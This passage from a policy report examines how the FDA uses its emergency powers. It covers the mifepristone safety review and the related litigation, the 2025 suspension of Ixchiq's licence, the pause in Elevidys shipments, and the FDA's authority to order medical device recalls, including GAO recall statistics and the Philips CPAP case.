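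The FDA can move faster than this, but only suspension is certain to be quick. The brief also pointed out that the Secretary can suspend a "supplemental application", which a firm files to change an approved drug. Kennedy might therefore be able to suspend a later change, such as the one that allowed pills by post, while leaving the drug on sale. A partial suspension would be less drastic than the phenformin order, but the Secretary would still have to find an imminent hazard.

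Joseph refused on April 7 to restore the in-person rule and paused the lawsuit until the FDA finished its review. According to the anti-abortion group Live Action, Joseph noted that the agency could take interim action if new information emerged. The existence of emergency powers thus helped justify waiting, even though only the Secretary could use the one that took effect immediately, and it had probably not been used for 49 years.

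Louisiana appealed, and on May 1 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, blocked the 2023 change. Two weeks later the Supreme Court put that order on hold until the appeal and any further Supreme Court proceedings end (U.S. Department of Justice, *Brief for Federal Appellees*, 2026), so patients can still receive the drug by mail under federal rules. The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal in September, and its judges questioned whether Louisiana had any right to sue (Perrone, *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue into next year*, 2026). It had not ruled by early December. A Texas judge has paused a separate challenge to the drug's approval until the review is over (Law360, *3 Things To Know*).

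The review will run into 2027, according to the timetable the government set out in October in FDA's *Federal Defendants' Status Report* (2026). The FDA is comparing complications among about 100,000 women who took mifepristone with those in a comparison group of similar size, and it plans to include a comparison with surgical abortion. It expects results by mid-December 2026 and a report by March 2027, eighteen months after Kennedy and Makary announced the review. It will decide whether to change the restrictions only after the report is complete.

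### The evidence on mifepristone's safety

Critics of the current rules have a reasonable complaint about how the FDA gathered its evidence. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit found that the agency had stopped requiring reports of non-fatal complications, then relied on the scarcity of such reports when it relaxed the rules again. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2024 without ruling on the evidence, because the doctors who had sued lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the case. In a May 2026 opinion, reproduced in a court filing by the manufacturer Danco (2026), the Fifth Circuit added that the FDA had conceded it had not adequately studied the safety of remote prescribing.

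Opponents of the drug also cite insurance claims. Novielli's *FDA admits in abortion pill lawsuit that HHS can suspend any drug* describes an analysis by the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, which found that serious complications became more common after in-person dispensing ended. Some involved ectopic pregnancies, which develop outside the womb and are not treated by mifepristone. A doctor who sees the patient in person has a better chance of finding one. Louisiana also says its Medicaid programme, which pays for poorer residents' health care, spent more than $92,000 in 2025 on hospital treatment for two women who had taken the drug.

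The FDA, however, has repeatedly reaffirmed the drug's safety over 25 years. Twenty legal academics, filing as Food and Drug Law Scholars and Professors (2026), argue that published research supported ending the in-person dispensing requirement. They add that Congress lets the FDA impose such restrictions only where they are needed, so the agency had to drop the requirement once it found it unnecessary. Medical organizations have made similar arguments about safety and access in briefs collected in the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Amicus Briefs*.

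The number of known deaths is also low. By the end of 2022, about 5.9 million American women had taken mifepristone, and the FDA had received reports of 32 deaths among them, or about 5 per million. Some of those deaths had other causes. Prescribers still had to report deaths after the reporting rules changed in 2016, so the change cannot explain the low figure, although reporting systems always miss some cases. By the measure Heckler used, mifepristone looks safer than phenylbutazone or penicillin.

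The insurance analysis compares complications before and after the FDA abolished the in-person rule, but it cannot easily isolate the effect of that change. The Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion about six months earlier, in June 2022, and many women then had to travel or obtain abortions in new ways.

The FDA's study should be more informative about serious complications, but it will probably reveal little about deaths. At the rate Heckler accepted for phenylbutazone, one or two women in a group of 100,000 would die, too few to measure the death rate reliably. Comparing the pills with surgical abortion also cannot show whether collecting them in person makes them safer. The FDA would have to compare women who received the same drug in different ways to find that out.

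An emergency suspension would be hard to justify on the present evidence. Louisiana's dispute is mainly about how patients obtain the drug, and the government has told several courts that the question can wait for an orderly review. The government could still change course under *Forsham*, in which Judge Corcoran accepted that a new analysis of old data could reveal an imminent hazard. But to suspend the drug, Kennedy would need results far worse than those known so far.

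### Why Secretaries have not used the power again

The law does not set a very high threshold for using the imminent-hazard power, so the threshold alone may not explain why the power is rarely used. Under the FDA's regulation, the test is whether a significant danger can wait for a hearing, and Corcoran allowed Califano to act on uncertain estimates and disputed science. Heckler's comparison with accepted drugs was a stricter standard than the regulation or Corcoran's ruling. This helps explain why the phenylbutazone petition failed, but the statute does not require the comparison, and a later Secretary could abandon it.

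Another explanation is that Congress gave the decision to a politician, who has more to lose from a controversial suspension than an FDA scientist does. There is less evidence for this. Heckler followed the advice of FDA staff when she refused, so a Commissioner with the same power would probably have refused too.

The FDA faces stronger pressure over mifepristone, from both sides. Anti-abortion groups and their allies in Congress want restrictions, and Justice Samuel Alito has criticised the slow pace of the FDA's study, according to Law360's *State of Louisiana v. FDA*. Other plaintiffs have sued because they consider the existing restrictions too strict, and in their cases federal judges in Hawaii and Virginia have ordered the FDA to reconsider its 2023 decision. A long review postpones a choice that would anger one side or the other. But an official who saw no emergency would also conduct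 a long review, so the delay does not prove that politics is the cause.

The best-supported explanation is that firms usually remove a dangerous drug before a Secretary has to decide. In its March brief, the government acknowledged that the FDA often responds to a safety problem by issuing a public warning or asking the firm to act. Its main example was ranitidine, a heartburn medicine sold as Zantac, which can contain a chemical that probably causes cancer. On April 1, 2020, the FDA wrote to all manufacturers asking them to withdraw it. Propoxyphene left the market in a similar way.

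Firms do sometimes fight a withdrawal. The FDA proposed to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in October 2020 and issued its final decision 914 days later, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*. That is more than twice the longest delay Califano had allowed for in the phenformin case. But the FDA's main objection to Makena was that it did not work, and an ineffective drug is much harder to present as an emergency than one that kills people.

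Phenformin and phenylbutazone are better tests, because both had caused deaths and were still on sale when the Secretary had to decide. Califano suspended phenformin, which killed at least 60 users per million. Phenylbutazone killed about 16 per million, and Heckler left it on the market.

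## Suspending a biologics licence: Ixchiq and Elevidys in 2025

The FDA can suspend the licences of vaccines, gene therapies and other biologics under a separate rule that does not involve the Secretary. In August 2025 an FDA official used it to take Ixchiq, a vaccine against the chikungunya virus, off the US market. A month earlier the FDA had asked Sarepta Therapeutics to stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease, but it never suspended the therapy's licence. Sarepta refused at first but agreed three days later, and the FDA let it resume most shipments a week after that.

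### The test for suspension

Under 21 CFR 601.6, the FDA Commissioner may suspend a licence on "reasonable grounds to believe" that a ground for revoking it exists and creates a danger to health. The eCFR's *Revocation of license* lists these grounds, which include a factory that inspectors cannot enter, a production change that the firm failed to report, and a product that is not "safe and effective for all of its intended uses". Because of the word "all", a product that is dangerous for only one group of patients may meet the last ground.

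In an ordinary revocation, the firm usually gets a reasonable time to fix the problem, then the offer of a hearing, and it can keep selling in the meantime. A suspension stops sales first, and the firm must notify its distributors and give the FDA its delivery records. According to FindLaw's *Suspension of license*, the FDA must then start revoking the licence or, if the firm agrees, put revocation on hold while the two resolve the matter. Under a rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, the FDA must expedite any hearing the firm obtains.

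On paper, this test is easier to meet than the one for drugs, since the danger need not be "imminent". The difference may be small in practice, because the FDA defines that word broadly for drugs. A more important difference is that this power, unlike the drug power, can be delegated. The Commissioner has delegated it to the director of the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, the part of the FDA that reviews these products. The centre's director and deputies have had authority to issue suspension notices since at least 1999, when the Federal Register (1999) published the delegation.

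### Recall orders for biologics and human tissue

The FDA can recall doses already in clinics under 42 U.S.C. 262(d), which covers a "batch, lot, or other quantity" of a biologic. The wording best suits a contaminated batch, although "other quantity" could presumably mean every dose on the shelf. There is no well-known example of the FDA using this power, and the agency did not use it against Ixchiq.

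The FDA has ordered a recall of human tissue, under separate rules against infectious disease. CryoLife, a Georgia company, processed donated tissue for transplants. Investigators linked a 23-year-old man's death to tissue that carried the bacterium *Clostridium sordellii*. Federal inspectors visited CryoLife in December 2001 and again the following spring, and the FDA sent a warning letter on June 17, 2002. CryoLife's replies did not satisfy the agency. On August 13, eight months after the first inspection, the acting head of the FDA's Atlanta office issued the *Order for Retention, Recall, and/or Destruction* (2002), which required the firm to recall, destroy or hold the suspect tissue.

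CryoLife's appeal put the destruction on hold, but the company quarantined its stock and recalled tissue that surgeons had not yet implanted. The FDA later let it release some tissue for 45 working days for urgent cases with no alternative, much as Califano had kept phenformin available to a few patients. In February 2003, however, an inspector for the FDA (2003) reported that CryoLife had failed to retrieve grafts known to be associated with infections, and counted at least twelve such grafts among those it had distributed.

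### Ixchiq: the pause, the new label and the suspension

Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and joint pain, and the pain can last for years. Ixchiq, a vaccine against it, contains a live, weakened form of the virus. The FDA licensed Ixchiq in November 2023 through accelerated approval, which lets a firm sell a product on indirect evidence of benefit while it runs further trials. For Ixchiq, that evidence was the antibodies people produced after vaccination. From the start, the label carried a warning that the vaccine could cause an illness like chikungunya.

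The FDA's own documents give the following dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 16 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) presents six serious US reports to its vaccine advisers |
| May 9 | The FDA and CDC recommend a pause for people aged 60 and over |
| August 6 | The FDA lifts the pause and approves a label advising most US travellers against the vaccine |
| August 15 | A database search finds four more serious reports, all from abroad |
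| August 21 | The FDA asks the manufacturer, Valneva, whether it will stop distribution |
| August 22, 1:35 p.m. | The suspension takes effect |

Valneva "did not indicate intent" to stop, centre director Vinayak Prasad wrote in *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*, his memo explaining the decision. The FDA suspended the licence a day after its question, whereas 94 days passed between the phenformin petition and Califano's order. In the suspension letter, the FDA (2025) warned that shipping the vaccine could now bring criminal penalties.

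### The evidence against Ixchiq

By August 15 the national database of vaccine reactions held reports of serious adverse events in 32 people, 25 of them outside the United States. Twenty-one had been hospitalized and three had died. Anyone can file a report, and a report does not prove that the vaccine caused the event. But FDA reviewers thought 26 of the cases looked like chikungunya, and five patients had tested positive for the vaccine strain of the virus. One of them, an 84-year-old man, died of encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain.

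Valneva estimated that about 53,400 people had received a dose. If the vaccine caused only the encephalitis death, it killed about 19 people per million recipients, close to the rate for penicillin that Heckler treated as acceptable in 1984. If it caused all three deaths, the rate was 56 per million, just below the bottom of Heckler's range for phenformin. One death more or fewer would change either figure greatly. Unlike penicillin, Ixchiq is given to people who are well, and nobody had yet measured how much disease it prevented.

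Four new reports had come in since August 6, when the FDA lifted its pause. Three concerned people aged 70 to 82, and the new label already warned of a higher risk for people over 65 with chronic illnesses. The fourth concerned a 55-year-old man with high blood pressure, whose fever, headache and sensitivity to light suggested meningitis or encephalitis. He was recovering by August 20. Prasad gave this case the most weight, as further proof that the danger was not confined to older people. But it was the seventh serious report in someone under 65, and five of the earlier six had also looked like chikungunya.

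Valneva (2025) replied that all four cases resembled reactions already known from trials and earlier reports, and Pharmaceutical Technology called the decision a U-turn. The criticism is fair as far as the new evidence goes. The centre's leadership had also changed. George Tidmarsh was acting director when staff gave a briefing on the label on August 4, and Prasad signed the suspension eighteen days later. Prasad may have judged much the same evidence more severely.

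The FDA's better argument was that the vaccine did more harm than good even before the new reports. In July, its analysts had compared the hospital stays Ixchiq would prevent with the serious reactions it would cause among travellers to an outbreak like that year's on the French island of La Réunion. The last column below is a check on their result, calculated from the reported cases and Valneva's dose estimates.

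| Traveller (figures per 100,000 doses) | Hospital stays prevented | Serious reactions, FDA estimate | Serious reactions, reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, trip of up to 4 weeks | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| 65 or over, trip of up to 4 weeks | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| Under 65, 6 months | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| 65 or over, 6 months | 220 | 250 | 136 |

On the FDA's estimates, the vaccine's risks exceed its benefits in every row of the table. On the reported rates, the risks still exceed the benefits for short trips, but the benefits are greater for six-month stays. The reported rates are probably too low, because many reactions go unreported. But the FDA's estimate for younger people is 23 times the reported rate and almost double its estimate for older people, even though the reports show a greater risk for older people. The FDA's estimates may come from clinical trials, where doctors follow every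 participant, but trials of a few thousand people give only rough figures for rare reactions.

The table is also based on the best case, in which the vaccine is 97% effective. When the analysts assumed effectiveness between 25% and 90%, they still broadly found net harm, even in an epidemic lasting a year. So the case against giving Ixchiq to ordinary holidaymakers was strong, but the August 6 label had already advised most of them not to have it. The suspension mainly affected people at high risk of infection, for whom the evidence of net harm was weakest.

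### How Valneva gave up the licence

The FDA planned to withdraw Ixchiq's approval permanently, using the faster procedure for products with accelerated approval. It gave Valneva ten working days to ask for a delay. Valneva sent a formal response and was still waiting to hear more in November.

In January 2026 the FDA also put on hold Valneva's permission to test Ixchiq in the United States. A younger adult abroad had fallen seriously ill after receiving three vaccines at once, including Ixchiq. Valneva (2026) called the vaccine a plausible cause but said none had been established. On January 19 the company announced that it was giving up the US licence, and the FDA revoked the licence on January 29 without ever holding a hearing on its evidence.

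Morgan Lewis had expected manufacturers to challenge suspensions, especially after a federal appeals court overturned the FDA's refusal to give another company, Vanda, a hearing. Valneva had little reason to pay for such a challenge. Ixchiq brought in €7.5 million of Valneva's €91 million in product sales in the first half of 2025, much of it from a single delivery to La Réunion. For the first nine months of the year, Valneva reported €7.6 million in Ixchiq sales and €8.6 million in costs to supply those doses.

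Revoking the licence may make it harder to find out whether the FDA was right. The FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation* (2026) released Valneva from nine promised studies, including a randomized trial that would have followed at least 10,000 vaccinated people to measure protection and severe reactions. Valneva said it still intended to carry out its planned studies, subject to talks with regulators. It still held licences in Europe, Canada, Britain and Brazil. The European Medicines Agency had also restricted Ixchiq in May 2025 but lifted the restriction in July, according to CIDRAP's *FDA suspends license for chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns*.

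### Elevidys: a request, a refusal and a pause

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease, mostly affecting boys, that destroys the muscles and often kills patients in their twenties or thirties. Elevidys is a single infusion that carries a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein these patients lack. Its benefit is uncertain. Axios' *Drugmaker refuses FDA request to pull gene therapy* reports that a clinical trial failed to meet its main goal of improving movement. By July 2025 almost 1,000 patients had received Elevidys. Two of them, teenage boys who could no longer walk, had died of liver failure. In June its maker, Sarepta, stopped shipping the treatment for patients who could not walk but continued to supply it for those who could.

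Then a third death became public, that of a 51-year-old man who had died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same type of virus to carry the gene. On July 18, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta (2025) refused and complained that it had first heard about the request from the media. It said there was no new sign of danger in patients who could walk, and that the man had received a different product, at a different dose, for a different disease. In a letter to families, it added that the choice should stay with patients, their families and their doctors.

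The FDA applied pressure in other ways the same day. It halted Sarepta's trials of gene therapies for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, the disease the man had. It also revoked Sarepta's "platform technology designation", which is meant to speed up development of other products based on the same technology. In the press release announcing its request, the FDA said, "The company refused to do so." Commissioner Makary told Bloomberg that the agency was considering whether Elevidys should stay on sale. Sarepta's shares fell by more than 35% that day, according to WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments*.

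Sarepta held out over the weekend, but on Monday, July 21, it announced a "voluntary" pause from close of business the next day. In the company's statement, its chief executive, Doug Ingram, called the decision painful and said that a productive relationship with the FDA required it, but he did not say that the company had changed its view of the evidence.

The pause for patients who could walk lasted six days. On July 25 the FDA announced that it was investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys. Sarepta replied that it had reported the death on June 18 and that the reporting doctor thought it unrelated to the treatment. On July 28 the FDA agreed that the treatment had not caused the death and recommended lifting the pause for patients who could walk. Sarepta told families that it would resume shipments imminently. In November the FDA approved a boxed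 warning, its most prominent type, for the label and limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk, the group Sarepta had been supplying before the request.

BioSpace's *FDA Does 180 on Sarepta, Freeing DMD Gene Therapy for Ambulatory Patients* called the episode "regulatory whiplash". Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* objected that the FDA had explained the Brazilian death but not the three deaths that prompted its request. The FDA gave a partial answer in a statement carried by TipRanks' *FDA recommends hold removal for Sarepta’s Elevidys for ambulatory patients*. The agency kept the pause for patients who could not walk, citing the two boys' deaths, and promised to keep listening to families affected by the disease.

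That position makes medical sense, because all three deaths were in patients who could not walk. But the FDA knew this on July 18, and it already had Sarepta's report of the Brazilian death. If that death was the reason for stopping all shipments, the FDA left it out of its announcement. A week later, Ingram told investors that the pause had given the FDA time to finish a safety review, as quoted in *Elevidys shipments for ambulatory DMD patients to resume* (Horak, 2025). This explanation is kinder to the FDA, because a short precautionary pause is easier to defend than a request based on evidence that the agency then set aside.

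### Why the FDA suspended one and not the other

| | Ixchiq | Elevidys |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths cited | 3 among about 53,400 people vaccinated, 1 of them almost certainly due to the vaccine | 2 among almost 1,000 patients, plus 1 in a trial of a related product |
| Time from request to halt | 1 day, by order | 4 days, by agreement |
| Revenue at stake | About 8% of Valneva's product sales | Sarepta's leading therapy |
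| Alternatives | A second vaccine, or avoiding mosquitoes | No other approved gene therapy for Duchenne |
| Type of approval | Accelerated | Full for patients who can walk, accelerated for the rest |
| Legal risk of shipping after the request | Criminal penalties once the suspension began | None from the request itself |

Elevidys had a far higher crude death rate than Ixchiq, with one death per 500 patients against one per 18,000. The FDA nevertheless had good medical reasons to be more cautious about suspending Elevidys. Sarepta had already stopped supplying it to the patients most at risk. Untreated Duchenne is also fatal, whereas most travellers who skip a chikungunya vaccine never catch the disease.

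The FDA can suspend a licence in a day, as it did with Ixchiq. WBUR explained the request to Sarepta by noting that formal removal can take months or years, which is true of ordinary revocation. The FDA could probably have made a legal case for suspending Elevidys too. In July the licence still covered patients who could not walk, so the agency could have argued that the product was not safe for "all" its intended uses. Showing a danger to health would have been harder, because those patients were no longer receiving the product.

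Commercial and legal differences, like the medical ones, could explain why the FDA suspended Ixchiq's licence but not Elevidys's. Sarepta had more money to lose than Valneva and had the support of patients' families, so it was more likely to go to court. Elevidys also had full approval for patients who could walk, so the FDA could not use the faster withdrawal procedure for them. Because there are only two cases and they differ in so many ways, we cannot tell which difference was decisive. Sarepta's public refusal may also have made the FDA less patient with Valneva a month later, but that is speculation.

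The cases show that a firm can refuse an FDA request without receiving an order, and that the FDA can still get what it asked for within days. Refusing may have become riskier since the Ixchiq suspension. Morgan Lewis thinks suspensions could give the agency "formidable negotiation leverage", and the next biologics company to receive such a request will know that Valneva had only a day.

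## Mandatory recall of medical devices

The FDA can order recalls of medical devices but not of ordinary drugs, so a device maker that refuses a recall request risks being ordered to comply. Congress granted this power in November 1990, in section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 360h(e)). The FDA used it four times in about the first two years. According to GAO, it has not ordered a device recall since 1992.

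### The weaker powers that came first

Since 1976 the FDA has had two other powers over dangerous devices. Section 518(a) lets it order a firm to notify doctors, patients and others of an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Section 518(b) lets it order a firm to submit a plan to repair the device, replace it or refund the price.

Section 518(b) is hard to use. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA must first offer a hearing. It then needs reasonable grounds to believe that the device fell short of the state of the art when the firm designed or made it, so the section cannot be used against a device that met that standard but later proved deadly. The FDA also needs reasonable grounds to believe that careless installation, maintenance or use by someone other than the firm did not cause the risk, and it must conclude that a warning would not be enough.

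As of 1990, the FDA had never used section 518(b). In a report quoted in the Federal Register (1996), the Senate blamed the section's "intricate findings and procedures". Section 518(e) is simpler because the FDA has to show only that the device is dangerous, not that anyone was at fault.

### What the FDA must find

The FDA must find a "reasonable probability" that the device would cause serious harm or death. Congress explained that this means "more likely than not", and the agency's 1994 draft procedures, *Medical Device Recall Authority*, adopted that definition. Temporary injuries that doctors can readily reverse do not count as serious harm unless they are life-threatening.

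The test in the Senate report was whether a device's "continued distribution" would cause serious harm. On this reading, a widely used device could meet the "more likely than not" standard even if it rarely failed, because small risks to individual patients add up. Suppose a pump kills one patient in every 10,000. If 7,000 more patients use it, the chance of at least one death is just over 50%. Hardly any device would meet the standard if it required harm to most of the people who use the device.

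The FDA has not committed to that calculation. It says the standard for ordering a recall closely matches the one for a class I recall, the most serious kind. When the agency drafted its procedures, firms were carrying out an average of 19 class I recalls a year, and the agency expected to order at most one or two recalls a year that would not otherwise have happened. FDA's *Supporting Statement for Medical Device Recall Authority* repeated the forecast after the agency finished the rules. Class I recalls have since risen to about 70 a year, and the FDA has ordered none of them.

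This record looks odd because under section 518(e) the Secretary "shall" issue an order after making the finding, whereas under the phenformin clause the Secretary "may" suspend a drug. The FDA keeps its discretion by deciding whether to make the finding. Under the final rules, it first tells the firm its view informally and lets the firm respond. If the firm then runs an adequate voluntary recall, the FDA "will not likely make such a finding", according to the Federal Register. This approach is defensible, since an effective recall removes most of the danger that an order would address.

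Political caution cannot easily explain the lack of orders, because the Secretary does not have to make the decision. In 1996, the directors of three FDA product centres, the heads of their compliance offices and the deputies of both could all use the device recall power.

### From the first order to the recall

The procedures are in 21 CFR Part 810. FDA staff first assess the device's hazard and the risk of stopping distribution when patients have no alternative. If the FDA makes the finding, it issues a cease distribution and notification order, which requires the firm to immediately stop supplying the device and tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it.

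The firm can then ask for a hearing on the first order and on whether the FDA should also order a recall. The device stays off the market in the meantime.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The firm stops distribution and notifies users | Immediately |
| The firm requests a hearing | By the date in the order, normally at least 3 working days after receiving it |
| The FDA holds the hearing | Normally at least 2 working days after the request, and within 10 working days of the order |
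| The FDA confirms, changes or cancels the order, or adds a recall | Within 15 working days of the hearing |
| The FDA reviews the firm's plan for the recall | Within 7 working days of receiving it |
| The FDA answers a request to end the order | Within 30 working days |

The recall order can therefore come up to 25 working days after the first order. A firm can ask for a written review instead of a hearing. If it asks for neither, the FDA has 15 working days from the first order to add a recall to it. The process could be much faster in an emergency, because Congress wanted the FDA to be able to give notice, hold the hearing and decide in a single day.

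Device companies asked for the orders to lapse if the FDA missed its deadlines, but the agency refused, citing public health. An order therefore stays in force when the FDA is late, which hurts the firm, whereas delay in an ordinary drug withdrawal keeps the product on sale.

Companies also complained that a hearing was of little use once they had told every hospital to stop using their product. The complaint had merit, since cancelling an order does not restore customers' confidence. The FDA replied that Congress had deliberately put the warning before the hearing, but the agency added the informal consultation to address some of the companies' concerns.

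The FDA can order a recall if the firm loses the hearing, if it ignores the first order, or if it obeys but its own recall fails. A firm that disobeys risks seizure of its goods, a court injunction, and civil or criminal penalties.

The FDA has to prepare its case quickly. The 2021 edition of its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* tells staff to collect test results, complaints and injury records before recommending an order. They must also find expert witnesses, which the manual calls "a difficult and time-consuming process", and give the firm their written evidence at least a day before the hearing. The manual warns that a danger is harder to present as serious if the FDA has spent months reviewing it. In the phenformin case, Judge Corcoran was more forgiving about old data.

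Under the manual, staff should also consider whether seizing or detaining the devices would be less work and more effective. For the riskiest devices, the FDA can also temporarily suspend approval if it makes the same finding of danger and first offers a hearing.

### Devices that an order cannot bring back

The FDA cannot order a firm to recall devices from individual patients, only to notify those patients of the danger. If the firm cannot identify many of the people at risk, the FDA has to publicize the danger itself.

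The FDA also cannot order a recall from hospitals when removing the device would be more dangerous than leaving it. A hospital with faulty ventilators and no spares, for example, might have to keep using them. Under the manual, the FDA can still order the recall if the firm can supply an equivalent, even a competitor's. The manual also says that the FDA has let some patients keep using a device subject to an order, with precautions, because they had no alternative.

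The ban on mandatory recalls from patients makes sense for implants, because removing one means surgery, but it is harder to justify for a bedside machine. A voluntary recall can include devices in people's homes, so in this respect it can be broader than a mandatory one.

### The four recall orders

The FDA has ordered recalls of a feeding pump, a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system and a disinfecting solution. It issued all four orders before it proposed the Part 810 procedures, which took effect in May 1997. It has never ordered a recall under those procedures.

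The feeding pump was the Dynafeed, an electronic pump that delivered liquid nutrition. Medline Industries, an Illinois company, began the recall by letter on September 9, 1991. Two other companies had made the pumps, and the recall covered about 3,325 of them nationwide. The wheelchair lift was the Century SAF-Lift, part of a whirlpool bath system.

Sporicidin, a company in Rockville, Maryland, almost certainly made the disinfecting solution. Hospitals used its cold sterilizing solution on reusable medical instruments, but the solution failed standard effectiveness tests. On December 13, 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency ordered the company to stop selling it, as the CDC reported at the time. The same day, the FDA went to court to seize five Sporicidin products and issued a cease-and-desist order against two of them as the first step towards a mandatory recall. The Federal Trade Commission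 also took the company to court.

Sporicidin settled with the FDA in May 1992, according to The Gray Sheet's *Sporicidin/FTC settlement*. GAO's *Hospital Sterilants* later concluded that the agencies had been right to stop sales. The solution cleaned instruments poorly, which exposed patients to serious infections, and the company had sold its products without FDA authorization. But GAO also called the FDA's wider regulation of hospital disinfectants "shoddy", because many other products were on sale without proof that they were safe and effective.

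### Thousands of recalls and no orders

In December 2025 GAO published a study of device recalls that firms had started between October 2019 and September 2024. Its auditors analysed the FDA's recall database, reviewed eight published studies, and interviewed FDA officials and ten outside groups representing manufacturers, doctors, hospitals, patients and others.

| How the recall started | Number | Share |
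|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer found the problem and recalled the device | 3,788 | 96% |
| The FDA found the problem and the manufacturer then recalled the device | 145 | 4% |
| The FDA formally requested the recall | 1 | Less than 0.1% |
| The FDA ordered the recall | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 3,934 | 100% |

These figures are good evidence that the FDA rarely has to force a recall that is already under consideration. They are weaker evidence that the voluntary system catches every dangerous device, because they would not include a defect that a manufacturer hid and the FDA missed.

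GAO's *Medical Devices* (2011) found the same pattern from 2005 to 2009, when firms started 3,510 recalls and the FDA ordered none. The two studies together cover ten years and 7,444 recalls.

The 2011 study also examined the FDA's files on 53 of the 131 class I recalls in the period it covered. Many firms had failed to retrieve or correct every device, in two cases for reasons that a legal order would not have fixed. One firm recalled 6,911 implantable defibrillators that could short-circuit, but could not account for 124 because it had no record of who had received them. Another recalled 1,570 stent systems for the arteries of the neck and recovered only 619, because hospitals had already used or thrown away the rest.

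FDA officials also lacked clear criteria for judging whether a recall had worked, and some reached opposite conclusions in similar cases. HHS agreed with GAO's recommendations, and Congress later wrote them into law, requiring the FDA to study recall trends, clarify how it checks recalls, set criteria for success and record why it closed each recall.

### The FDA's limited control over voluntary recalls

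Fourteen years later, GAO's main legal concern was that the FDA cannot make a firm follow its advice on how to carry out a voluntary recall. The recall strategy sets out whom the firm will contact, how, and whether the public needs a warning. The FDA has much more control when it orders a recall.

| | Recall started by the firm | Recall ordered by the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The firm writes it, and the FDA can only recommend changes | The firm writes it, and the FDA can change it |
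| Checks that customers received the notice and acted on it | Recommended | Required |
| Progress reports to the FDA | Requested | Required |

FDA officials told GAO about several disagreements with manufacturers. In one, the manufacturer refused to issue a press notice that the agency wanted. The FDA can publish its own warning in such cases, but some of the groups GAO interviewed said that conflicting messages confuse people. In other cases, manufacturers told doctors about a problem and saw no need to contact patients directly. One manufacturer wanted to change a device's instructions, but the FDA thought it should remove the device. The manufacturer agreed to removal after emails and several conference calls.

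The silicone breathing tube described earlier shows how much the choice of strategy matters. The manufacturer's prompt safety notice in 2022 only gave customers new advice on what to do if a tube became blocked. The company did not tell them to stop using the tubes until July 2024. By then it had received 77 complaints, some involving brain injury or death. It is unclear whether the FDA had pressed for removal sooner.

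The FDA could gain control of the strategy for a voluntary recall by making the recall mandatory. Officials told GAO that this would require the full procedure for an order, which takes too much time and staff. If the FDA and a company disagree over a letter to patients, for example, the agency can therefore only try to persuade the company or use an order it finds too cumbersome for such a dispute. GAO recommended that HHS consider asking Congress for authority to require changes to voluntary recalls.

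### Skipped checks and late closures

More authority would not help much without staff to use it. FDA officials said they often skip reviewing firms' progress reports and visiting customers to check that a recall has worked. They concentrate on the most serious recalls and on the early stages. In late 2024, the FDA began hiring three more recall staff and arranged for a contractor, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the hiring, and the contract was also cancelled.

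Delays are worst at the last stage, when the FDA closes, or "terminates", a recall. It is supposed to do this within three months of the firm completing the recall, once officials are satisfied that the firm has made all reasonable efforts. The FDA missed this goal in 74% of cases, compared with 51% in the 2011 study. The true figure is probably higher, because GAO allowed 90 business days, which is more than four months, and could measure only the 1,408 recalls that the FDA had already closed. For class I recalls, the average wait was 263 business days, or about a year.

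Closing a recall late is less dangerous than it sounds, because by then the firm believes it has finished the work. The delay may instead lead patients to avoid a device that the manufacturer has already fixed. The skipped checks are more worrying, because without them the FDA may not learn that a hospital never received the warning.

HHS agreed to work out how many staff the FDA needs for recalls and what skills they should have, but said only that it would consider the recommendation on new legal authority. GAO still listed both recommendations as open in May 2026.

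### The Philips breathing machines

In June 2021 Philips began a voluntary recall of millions of ventilators and continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP) machines, which treat sleep apnoea by blowing air through a mask. The foam used to muffle the machines' noise could break down and release particles or chemicals into the air patients breathed. FDA inspectors later found that Philips had known of problems with the foam by about 2015.

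In March 2022 the FDA used one of the two older powers, section 518(a), to order Philips to notify patients and others of the recall, because the company's own efforts had left too many people unaware of it. That May the agency proposed, but never issued, an order under the other power, section 518(b), which would have required a plan to repair, replace or refund the price of machines made after November 2015. In April 2024 a federal court approved a settlement that restricted sales of new machines and required Philips to complete remedies for patients.

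From 2021 to 2024, the FDA received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines, according to GAO. The reports do not show that the foam killed anyone. In a group of a million adults with a death rate of 1% a year, 10,000 would die each year whatever machine they used. News of a recall also encourages people to report deaths they would not otherwise have connected with a device. But some deaths may go unreported, which could make the number too low.

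The uncertainty about cause would have made a recall order harder to defend, because the FDA would have had to show that serious harm was more likely than not. An order would also have done little for most patients, because Philips was already recalling the machines and section 518(e) does not cover devices in people's homes, where most of them were. Some patients could not safely stop treatment while they waited for a replacement.

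A recall order would still have given the FDA control over the recall strategy, and it would have immediately stopped distribution of the affected machines had any remained in the supply chain. The notification order achieved part of this with a lower standard of proof and no hearing.

Patients most needed a safe replacement, and section 518(b) was the FDA's only direct power to order one. To use it, the agency would have had to prove that the design fell short of the standards of its time, a requirement that Congress had criticised in 1990. The proposed cut-off of November 2015 probably reflects that requirement, since the case was stronger for machines that Philips made after it learned of the problem. The settlement came almost three years after the recall began.

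## Mandatory recall of food

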